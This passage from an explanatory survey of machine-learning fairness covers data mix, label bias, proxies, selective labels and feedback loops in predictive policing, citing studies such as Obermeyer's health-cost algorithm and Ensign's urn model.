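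Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations of why some groups are more sensitive than others: the group was rare in the original training data, the original model did badly on it, or one of its labels was much more common than the other. None was consistently supported. A group's share of the original training data had no statistically significant correlation with its sensitivity in any of the real datasets. The original model's accuracy on a group correlated with sensitivity in the X-ray and comment data, and label imbalance correlated with it in the comment data, so these two factors may matter in some settings.

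Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the pretrained model represents the two groups separately. The representation is a list of numbers that the neural network computes for each image or text, and its last layer computes the prediction from that list. The researchers measure the separation by comparing how these numbers are distributed in each group, among cases with the same label. Their measure, total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

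Colour is irrelevant to telling odd digits from even ones, and a model trained for that task represented red and green digits in almost the same way. A model trained further only on red digits still worked on green ones. But digits below five look different from higher digits, and the model represented them differently. Cutting either set's share of the training data sharply reduced accuracy on that set. The colour groups and the digit groups had equal shares, equal starting accuracy and equal proportions of odd and even digits, so the three common explanations could not account for the difference between the colour and digit results.

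Greater separation also went with greater sensitivity in the real datasets. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers retrained the whole model or trained one from scratch. They tried to show that separation causes sensitivity by penalising separation during the original training on X-rays. The penalty reduced separation by about 13% and the average slope from 0.010 to zero. But it also lowered overall accuracy from 79% to 74%, so it may have affected sensitivity by damaging the model in other ways.

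### What the theorem proves

Alloula and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a group's share can matter. Take two models that have the same fixed representation and differ only in their last layers, which were trained on different mixes. If the distance between the groups' representations is at most ε for each label, then for either group g:

|accuracy₁(g) − accuracy₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |accuracy₁ − accuracy₂|

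The terms without a g are the two models' overall accuracies, with each label counted equally. The last layer computes its answer only from the representation, so if the groups' representations nearly coincide, a new last layer cannot change accuracy much for one group without changing it for the other. If ε is 0.05 and the two models have equal overall accuracy, a group's accuracy can differ between them by at most 10 percentage points.

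A model can represent two groups differently and still classify both well, so the theorem does not prove that a group's share matters when the separation is large. The theorem also assumes a fixed representation, and in that setting none of the measured accuracy slopes was above 0.02. The large slopes appeared when the researchers retrained the whole model. The separation stayed roughly constant during retraining, so the explanation plausibly applies there too, but the researchers have not proved that it does.

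The estimates of ε can also be too low or too high. The researchers compared the representations one number at a time and averaged the distances, which can understate the distance between the full representations. Small samples can inflate the estimate. In the skin-lesion data, even randomly chosen groups appeared to be more than 0.25 apart, so the limit on the change in accuracy was above 50 points and of little use.

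The measure may still help people decide which data to collect. With two large models pretrained on medical images, it correctly predicted that balancing X-ray views would matter more than balancing sex or race. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse such results to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups. Finding no effect when patients are grouped as "white" and "non-white" does not rule out an effect for a particular ethnic group.

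### Choosing the mix

A lender that can afford a fixed number of files must decide how to divide them. Rolf and colleagues extend the error curve that Chen and colleagues used, by separating the benefit of a group's own cases from the benefit of everyone's:

error of group g = σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of cases from group g and n is the total number. The constant σ_g describes how much the group depends on its own cases, τ_g how much it depends on the total, and δ_g the error that remains with unlimited data. The exponents p and q determine how fast the error falls. If γ_g is the group's share of the people the system will judge, the share of the sample that minimises overall error is:

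best share of group g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ (γ_h σ_h²)^(1/(p+1))

where the sum runs over all groups h. If σ is the same for every group and p is 1, the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the groups' shares of the population. A lender whose applicants are 90% group A and 10% group B should then take 25% of its files from group B. Compared with a proportional sample of 10,000, this cuts the part of group B's error that depends on its own cases by 60% and raises group A's by 20%. The average over all applicants falls by 20%. Under these assumptions, a proportional sample is worse even for a lender that cares only about overall accuracy.

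If σ is zero for every group, any mix is equally good. This is the case where a second job means the same thing in both groups. On the curve, adding cases from one group never increases the other's error, so it cannot describe the case where the groups' patterns conflict and the formula is too simple to fit both.

Rolf and colleagues varied groups' shares of the training data in five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online-course records and the Adult income data. Overall error changed little across a wide middle range of shares, but the errors of individual groups often changed considerably. Overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% of the photographs, and when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the skin-lesion sample. Reweighting methods, which count each case from a small group more heavily, sometimes helped when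 a group was very scarce, but they helped less than a better mix of training data did.

The best mix is hard to calculate in advance. Rolf and colleagues fitted their curve to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used it to choose the mix of two genres that should minimise error on the worse-served genre. On average, this mix did better on that measure than equal or proportional samples. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new sample of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%. Alloula and colleagues found the same kind of curve too unstable to use on their X-ray data. Overall error changes little in the middle range, so a lender can avoid very small shares for either group without knowing the exact optimum.

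## Past discrimination recorded in the labels

Training pushes a model's scores towards the labels, so even a model that predicts every label correctly will reproduce the errors in them. Suppose the lender's staff gave only group A borrowers extra time before recording a default, and so recorded 70 of group B's 700 repayers as defaulters. The files would then show 370 defaults among group B's 1,000 borrowers, a rate of 37% instead of 30%.

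If one in ten of group B's repayers, chosen at random, receives one of these false labels, a group B borrower with a true risk of p has a recorded risk of p + 0.1(1 − p). A true risk of 20% becomes 28%, which is above the lender's threshold of 25%. The lender therefore refuses anyone in group B whose true risk is above about 17%, while lending to people in group A whose risk is as high as 25%.

Testing on held-back files does not expose the fault, because the same staff labelled them. For example, suppose a model predicts every recorded label correctly on a test set with 200 people from group B. Of these, 140 repaid, but the files list 14 of the 140 as defaulters. The model flags all 14, and the test counts them as correct predictions. The measured false positive rate is therefore zero, although the true rate is 10%. The scores also look calibrated, since the files record 37% of group B as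 defaulters.

The files would look the same if 37% of group B had really defaulted. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, argue that every method for measuring or correcting bias therefore relies on assumptions about how the data arose. Some of these assumptions are ethical, because someone has to decide which differences between groups a model should preserve.

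### Medical costs used as a measure of illness

Labels can also be accurate records of the wrong quantity. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They use commercial software to find these patients, and by industry estimates such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using its inputs and scores and the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

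The algorithm did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, which stood in for the need for care. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

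Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients can still have trouble arranging transport, time off work or child care. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination by doctors and mistrust of the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Those with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that predicts these costs accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

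To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
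| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training a model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients above the cut-off, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The study is better known for a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which came from a simulation rather than a retrained model. The researchers took the original scores and replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

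Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores. If the programme had instead enrolled the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, 29.2% would have been Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

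Cost was a defensible choice because the programme was partly meant to save money and cost predictions are easy to check against insurance claims. A count of chronic conditions also has a weakness, because a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, so the count may understate how ill the Black patients were.

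### Arrests and hiring decisions

Courts have a harder version of this problem, because nobody has a full record of crimes to compare with arrest records. Judges in the United States often use risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant. The scores are supposed to estimate future crime, but the labels are usually arrests or convictions. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite research in Seattle which found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study estimated actual speeding from mobile phone movement and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for differences in speeding.

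When the label is arrest, an informative feature can make predictions of crime worse. Suppose people in each of two districts commit an average of one offence a year, and police make an arrest for half of the offences in one district and a quarter in the other. Two people, one from each district, were each arrested once last year. The table gives the best predictions for next year, assuming each person offends at a constant rate and these rates are exponentially distributed.

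| District | Expected offences | Expected arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Lightly policed | 1.60 | 0.40 |

If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a more heavily policed district, that person has probably offended less, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. A model that uses the district as an input will correctly predict more arrests for that person. A judge who reads the score as a risk of crime will wrongly rank that person as more likely to offend. Without the district, the model would give both people the same score.

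Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for models in which a feature enters linearly. If, among people alike in all other features, the feature correlates with the label and the true outcome in opposite directions, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome. However, checking the correlation with the true outcome requires data on that outcome. The researchers also examined the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county, but they had to simulate who went on to offend, so the results depend on their assumptions about the effect of neighbourhood on crime.

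Hiring records have a similar weakness, since they show whom a company chose and not who would have done the job well. The standard example is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that the company had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon's engineers made the models neutral to the terms they had found, but could not rule out similar bias from other terms. The company abandoned the project by early 2017. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to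 evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

People usually attribute this case to biased hiring decisions, which may be right, but there is little public evidence for it. Dastin's article does not specify which outcome the models learned to predict, and it also reports that they often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) suggests another possible cause. If the features omit something relevant to the job that differs between men and women, a model may use signs of gender instead, even when the labels are fair.

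In a study of 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, a model trained on the admissions officers' real scores gave an application 0.64 points less, on a scale from 4 to 20, when a language model had rewritten it to look like a man's. The margin of error was wide, at 0.56 points. The difference almost vanished when the researchers added better information about applicants' records, which suggests that the officers had not been biased against men.

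### Removing a group compared with changing its labels

Researchers can test whether false labels do more damage than leaving people out of the data by introducing each fault separately into the same dataset. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues did this with seven datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). They used one dataset twice, once for sex and once for marital status, which gave eight comparisons between a historically advantaged group and a disadvantaged one.

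One set of experiments removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Another kept everyone but changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Each experiment was repeated ten times. The test sets were unaltered random samples of the original data, and no model used the group attribute as a feature.

Here the positive outcome is one that is good for the person, such as a high income or not reoffending, which is the opposite of the lender's convention. In the two medical datasets, it means having a disease, because a diagnosis leads to care. The equal opportunity gap is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The first six rows of the table give the gaps for logistic regression, and the rows for the two sets of medical images give the gaps for neural networks.

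| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income): women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult (income): unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime (local crime rates): non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| German (credit): people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
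| COMPAS (reoffending): African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment): non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| NIH (chest X-rays): women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions): people with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group changed none of these gaps by more than 0.03. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap for women in the Adult and X-ray data but significantly narrowed it for unmarried people. Changing 20% of the favourable labels widened seven of the eight gaps, four of them significantly. In the Adult data, the share of high-income women the model identified fell from 53% to 40%, while the share for men stayed at 61%.

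The gap can also understate the damage. With all the favourable labels changed, the gap in the COMPAS data was 0.15, slightly smaller than at the start. But the model now predicted that nearly everyone would reoffend, and the true positive rate had fallen from 68% to 7% for African Americans and from 85% to 22% for white defendants.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation and that label bias matters more. For these datasets, the first claim is well supported, and it agrees with the small effects that Alloula and colleagues found in chest X-rays. The comparison between the two faults is uneven, however, because turning favourable labels into unfavourable ones directly teaches a model to miss favourable cases, which is what the gap measures. There is also no common scale for comparing a change to a fifth of a group's favourable labels with the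 removal of some number of people. On another measure, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, removing women from the Adult data widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.11 for random forests. Ceccon and colleagues also warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion.

They also tested the two faults together. With 20% of the favourable labels changed, models trained without the disadvantaged group had smaller gaps than models trained with it in six of the eight comparisons. This can happen with the lender's homeowners, who have a true default rate of 20% in both groups. The false labels raise the recorded rate for group B's homeowners to 28%, but a model trained only on group A gives all homeowners a score of 20%, and the lender approves them. Training only on group A doesn't help with borrowers who have second jobs, because group A's pattern is reversed in group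 B.

The evidence that leaving people out helps them is weak, though. For women in the Adult data, the improvement was 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across repetitions. The only clear improvement was 0.13, for unmarried people, and leaving them out helped by 0.07 even when the labels were unaltered. In the X-ray data, women did better when they were included. Correcting the labels, where that is possible, would keep the information that exclusion discards.

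### Why deleting the group attribute fails

None of Ceccon and colleagues' models had the group attribute, and neither did the medical cost algorithm. Jones and Glocker explain why this offers so little protection, by writing a model's prediction as a weighted average. For the lender it is:

score = P(A | x) × risk in group A + P(B | x) × risk in group B

Here x is an applicant's features, P(A | x) and P(B | x) are the probabilities that someone with those features belongs to group A or group B, and the risks are the recorded risks for people with those features. Of the homeowners in the earlier example, 450 are from group A, with a recorded default rate of 20%, and 50 are from group B, with a recorded rate of 28%.

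If the other features identify group B's homeowners with certainty, their score is 28%, and the lender refuses them just as it would if the files stated their group. If the features give no information about membership, P(B | x) is 10% for every homeowner. The larger group's correct labels then mostly offset the false ones, so all the homeowners score 20.8% and the lender approves them.

Ceccon and colleagues measured the combined strength of the proxies for group membership in each dataset by training a second model to predict each person's group from the other features. The model's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, ranged from 0.68 in the Folktables data to more than 0.99 for sex in the chest X-rays. The four comparisons with the strongest proxies also had the four largest gaps when all the favourable labels were changed. When the researchers removed the features that revealed most about group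 membership, one at a time, false labels had less effect on the gap, especially in the Adult data. A lender that did this would lose any information those features contain about repayment.

Medical images vary even more in how accurately a model can predict a patient's group from them. Jones and Glocker report AUCs for predicting sex that range from 0.64 with photographs of the retina to 0.99 with chest X-rays. In eleven comparisons between groups, they relabelled a quarter of one group's diseased patients as healthy in the training data and tested the resulting models on correct labels. Where the AUC was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above that, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to identify, and the other group was mostly unaffected.

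Isley and colleagues converted the master's applications into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text, and predicted applicants' gender from them with an AUC of 0.996. They then used a language model to replace names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender with neutral wording, but the AUC was still 0.81.

To test what this does to decisions, they raised men's scores by an average of b points in the training data and lowered women's by the same amount. If a model predicts these altered scores perfectly, the difference it makes between the male and female versions of an application is:

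bias = baseline bias + 2b × (average change in the predicted probability that the applicant is male)

The last term was 0.91 for the original embeddings, so almost all of the artificial bias passed into the model. When b reached 2.5 points, the top fifth of applicants by predicted score included almost no women.

The researchers also tried replacing the embeddings with 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant, such as past coursework and work experience. These criteria predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.62, and a model that used them treated male and female versions of an application almost identically. Using them protects against labels that penalise women for being women, but not against labels that overvalue a legitimate criterion. When Isley and colleagues simulated scores that favoured economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the quality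 of the admitted class fell as the favouritism grew.

Other methods try to remove group information from a model's internal representation. In Jones and Glocker's tests, these methods improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group when group membership was clear from the images, and reduced it for both groups when it was not. They also prove that if the test data come from the same source as the training data, removing group information that an ordinary model would use must discard something that helps to predict the test labels. A lender that tests such a method on its own falsely labelled files may therefore measure lower accuracy even when its decisions have improved.

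### False labels and the choice of threshold

False labels can also distort a decision after training, when someone uses them to set the threshold. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, studied this with mammograms and a model that detects dense breast tissue. They grouped the images by which of three manufacturers made the scanner, and a neural network could tell these groups apart perfectly. For comparison, they also divided the images at random into three groups, which the network could not tell apart at all. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two "dense" categories as not dense.

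Each model's threshold was set to give a 10% false positive rate on a separate validation set. The table shows the true positive rate for the mislabelled group, measured using correct labels.

| Mislabelled group | All labels correct | False labels in training only | False labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random third of images | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm (3% of images) | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
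| GE (8%) | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic (89%) | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

Most of the harm to the two small groups came from training, because the model learned a separate, faulty pattern for their images, while the threshold suited the large group. For Hologic, the threshold caused nearly all the harm. When the validation set labelled many dense images as not dense, each one the model flagged counted as a false positive. Keeping the measured false-positive rate at 10% required a much higher threshold, which made the model miss almost half of the dense images. With correct validation labels, it found nearly 90% of them despite its faulty training. This supports Ceccon and colleagues' advice to use scarce, carefully labelled data for evaluation before adding it to the training set.

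### How realistic the artificial errors are

These experiments change labels at random within a group or category, but real errors are likely to follow a pattern. The lender's staff would mislabel people who paid slightly late, and those people may differ from other repayers in income or type of work. A model could then learn to penalise that type of work, which it would not learn from random errors. The error rates of 20%, 25% and 30% are also arbitrary and were not based on how many errors real records contain. Stanley and colleagues note that their results for scanner makers may not apply to social groups.

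Researchers also have to treat the original labels as correct. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets "unbiased", meaning only that they are random samples of the original data. The COMPAS labels come from criminal records, so a crime that led to no arrest is also missing from the test set. The paper proposes detecting label bias without clean labels by checking whether a model ranks one group's cases less accurately. This measure rose in most datasets when the researchers added false labels, but it barely changed in COMPAS. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

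Measuring the errors in real labels requires a second source of information, such as the laboratory results that Obermeyer and colleagues used or the surveys of drug delivery in Seattle. The lender could have a reviewer who doesn't know the borrowers' groups recheck several hundred borrowers' payment histories, using one definition of default. This would reveal the 70 false defaults, but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

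## Outcomes known only for the people who were selected

A lender observes repayment or default only on the loans it approved, so rejected applicants have no label in its data. Similarly, a court learns who reoffends before trial only among the defendants it releases, and an employer learns who does a job well only among the people it hires. Such records have selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determined whose outcomes could be observed.

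The missing labels can far outnumber the recorded ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 applications to LendingClub, an American online lender. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default, and rejected 337,277 applications. If LendingClub had funded every applicant, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% (if every rejected applicant had repaid) to 89% (if none had).

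### What a strict rule leaves in the files

Suppose 1,000 renters from each group apply to the lender, with files that are identical apart from group membership. The two groups are equally risky. Loan officers interview the renters and accurately judge how steady their incomes are, but do not record these judgments. They accept group A renters whose incomes they judge to be very or moderately steady, but accept group B renters only if they judge their incomes to be very steady.

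| Officer's impression | Applicants in each group | True default rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 10% | Accepted | Accepted |
| Middling | 300 | 20% | Accepted | Refused |
| Weak | 400 | 50% | Refused | Refused |
| Total | 1,000 | 29% | 600 accepted, 15% default | 300 accepted, 10% default |

A model trained on the accepted renters will give group A a score of 15% and group B a score of 10%. Both are below the lender's threshold of 25%, so a lender that replaces its officers with the model will accept every renter, and 29% of them will default. The scores also favour group B, because the officers were so strict with that group that only its safest renters are in the files.

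Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this effect "bias reversal". They prove that if decision-makers use informative facts that the model lacks, being stricter towards a group makes the model's scores for that group more favourable or leaves them unchanged. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the model's inputs include each person's group.

The same history can produce the opposite error. If the lender counts every refused renter as a defaulter, the recorded default rate becomes 49% for group A and 73% for group B. If the lender instead trains a model to copy the officers' decisions, the model will predict refusal for 40% of group A's renters and 70% of group B's. Rambachan and Roth prove that models trained in either way inherit the bias.

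They illustrated both effects with records of police searches in New York. Harsh treatment creates more labels in this case, because the police find out whether someone is carrying contraband only by searching them. The researchers hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and varied how biased the searches were. As the bias against African Americans grew, a model trained on the results of searches placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model trained to predict who would be searched placed more.

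From the files alone, the lender can conclude only that between 3% and 73% of all group B's renters would default. A more exact estimate requires assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two:

- Among people with the same recorded features, those accepted and those refused would have the same outcomes on average. The officers' interviews make this false for the renters.
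- Every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. If the officers had refused all group B renters, any score for them would have to come from group A's renters or group B's homeowners, who may behave differently.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard statistical corrections often fail even when the model has all the information the decision-makers had. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. This helps if the experts are right, but it would copy any prejudice they share.

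Lenders call assigning estimated labels to refused applicants "reject inference". *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that its method outperformed earlier ones on a real dataset. However, *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 of those default, and concludes that the data cannot determine the quantity reject inference is meant to correct. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while the true positive rate collapses.

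### Learning from lenient judges

Decision-makers often apply different standards, and these differences can reveal some of the missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses them to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers. Its method, called contraction, requires cases to be assigned to the decision-makers at random.

For example, suppose the most lenient judge in a court sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900. Stricter judges release 700 of every 1,000, and 130 of those 700 reoffend. To find out whether an algorithm would do better at the same release rate, a researcher takes these steps:

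1. Start with the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, all of whom have known outcomes.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's risk score.
3. Remove the 200 with the highest scores, as if the algorithm had detained them.
4. Count the reoffenders among the remaining 700.

If the count is 100, the algorithm would have prevented 30 of the 130 repeat offences without detaining more people. Random assignment makes the judges' caseloads comparable even in ways nobody recorded, such as how defendants behaved in court.

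Contraction cannot evaluate a release rate above the most lenient judge's 90%. It also works less well if that judge saw few cases, or if the algorithm would have released many of the 100 people the judge detained. A researcher could extrapolate the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, but only by assuming that the trend continues. For the lender, contraction would help only if applications reached the officers at random and some officers were lenient towards group B.

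### Fair to borrowers, unfair to applicants

Selective labels also undermine tests of fairness. Suppose 1,000 applicants in each group would repay, and the model's scores are accurate. In the past, the lender accepted all 1,000 in group A but only the 500 with the best scores in group B. It now wants equal true positive rates, with repayment as the positive outcome, so it sets a threshold for each group that 80% of the known repayers pass.

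| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, accepted in the past | 1,000 | 500 |
| Pass the new threshold | 800 | 400 |
| True positive rate in the lender's files | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 80% | 40% |

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that under fairly general conditions, equalising true positive rates among accepted applicants leaves the disadvantaged group worse off among all applicants. The group's accepted applicants who repaid have unusually good scores, so a threshold that passes 80% of them passes a smaller share of the group's other repayers. In their simulated lending example, the disadvantaged group remained worse off at every equalised rate from 58% to 95%.

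This does not contradict Rambachan and Roth. In their model, unrecorded information makes the scores for the harshly treated group too favourable. In Kallus and Zhou's lending example, the scores are correct and the fairness adjustment causes the harm. A lender might face both effects and could not tell from its files which was larger.

Kallus and Zhou also trained a model on New York's stop-and-frisk records to predict who was carrying a weapon. They adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. Then they reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct. The estimated share of innocent people targeted stayed at 11% for white people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. The estimates assume that, within a precinct and racial group,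 the people police stop resemble the other residents, which seems unlikely because officers choose whom to stop.

Weighting could help a lender that keeps the files of refused applicants. A borrower who had a one-in-four chance of acceptance would count four times, to represent themselves and three similar applicants whom the lender refused. But weighting cannot represent the lower-scoring half of group B's repayers in the example, because the lender accepted none of them.

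### When decisions produce the next data

A lender that retrains its model each year learns from loans that the previous model approved. If the scores understate a group's risk, the lender sees the defaults and can adjust, but if they overstate it, the lender refuses the applicants and never sees the repayments that would prove the scores wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that publishing a model can change who applies, before the model determines whose outcomes the lender observes.

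Researchers have studied such loops most closely in predictive policing, where software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent it with an urn of coloured balls. A city has one officer and two districts, north and south. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in the north and black balls for crimes recorded in the south. Each day has three steps:

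1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the district of that colour. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add one ball of the same colour. Otherwise, add nothing.

If the true rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the city could end up sending 90% of its patrols to one of two identical districts.

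With unequal rates, all the patrols eventually go to one district. Suppose the rate is 10% in the north and 11% in the south. If b is the current share of black balls, the probability that the next ball added is black is:

0.11b / (0.11b + 0.10(1 − b))

On average, the share of new balls that are black is larger than b, the share already in the urn, unless b is 0 or 1. It is 52.4% when half the balls in the urn are black, and 81.5% when 80% are. The share of black balls in the urn therefore keeps rising towards 100%, although the south has only 52.4% of the crime. The model counts the south's higher crime rate twice, because the officer goes there more often and also finds more crime per visit.

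Ensign and colleagues correct this by changing the third step. When the officer finds a crime, they draw a second ball and add the new one only if the second ball's colour differs from the first. The chance of adding a ball on a given day is then:

- Red: (1 − b) × 0.10 × b
- Black: b × 0.11 × (1 − b)

The factor b(1 − b) is the same for both colors, so new balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11, and the black share settles at 52.4%. Applied to policing, the correction means that if police go to a district on 90% of days, the city discards 90% of the crimes they discover there before retraining the software. This wastes data, and learning is slow when one district gets nearly all the patrols.

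Crimes reported by residents enter the records no matter which district the officer patrols, which weakens the feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and both reflect the true rates, the paper's formula gives the south 53.6% of patrols instead of 52.4%. With true rates of 10% and 20%, the district with more crime would get 73% of patrols instead of 67%. The model leaves out any effect of patrols on crime, and the correction may fail if police find, or residents report, a larger share of crimes in one district than in the other.

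### Drug crime in Oakland

Ensign and colleagues built on *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which simulated how police in Oakland, California, might have used PredPol, a commercial program whose developers had published its algorithm. Police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city and estimated that drug use was spread far more evenly.

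Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This result reflects bias in the original records, since the simulation did not yet include feedback. To simulate feedback, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for other areas.

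Ensign and colleagues applied their urn model to the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district, but the model sent all of them there. With the correction, the share settled near 56.7%.

Neither study observed the software in use. As Mic reported in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company replied that it does not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Victims usually report burglaries and car thefts, so records of those crimes depend less on where police patrol.

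### Evidence from Los Angeles and Baltimore

A randomised trial in Los Angeles provides some evidence from actual use. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps marking 20 small target areas. Each day, either an algorithm or a human analyst was randomly assigned to choose the areas. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial mix of people arrested between the algorithm's days and the analyst's days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the areas it chose also had more crime. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, describes this as research by PredPol's own founders.

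In the trial, the algorithm did not make arrests noticeably more skewed than the analysts' maps did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods. It was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because the method changed from day to day within each division, and any distortion that built up in the crime records would have affected the days using either method.

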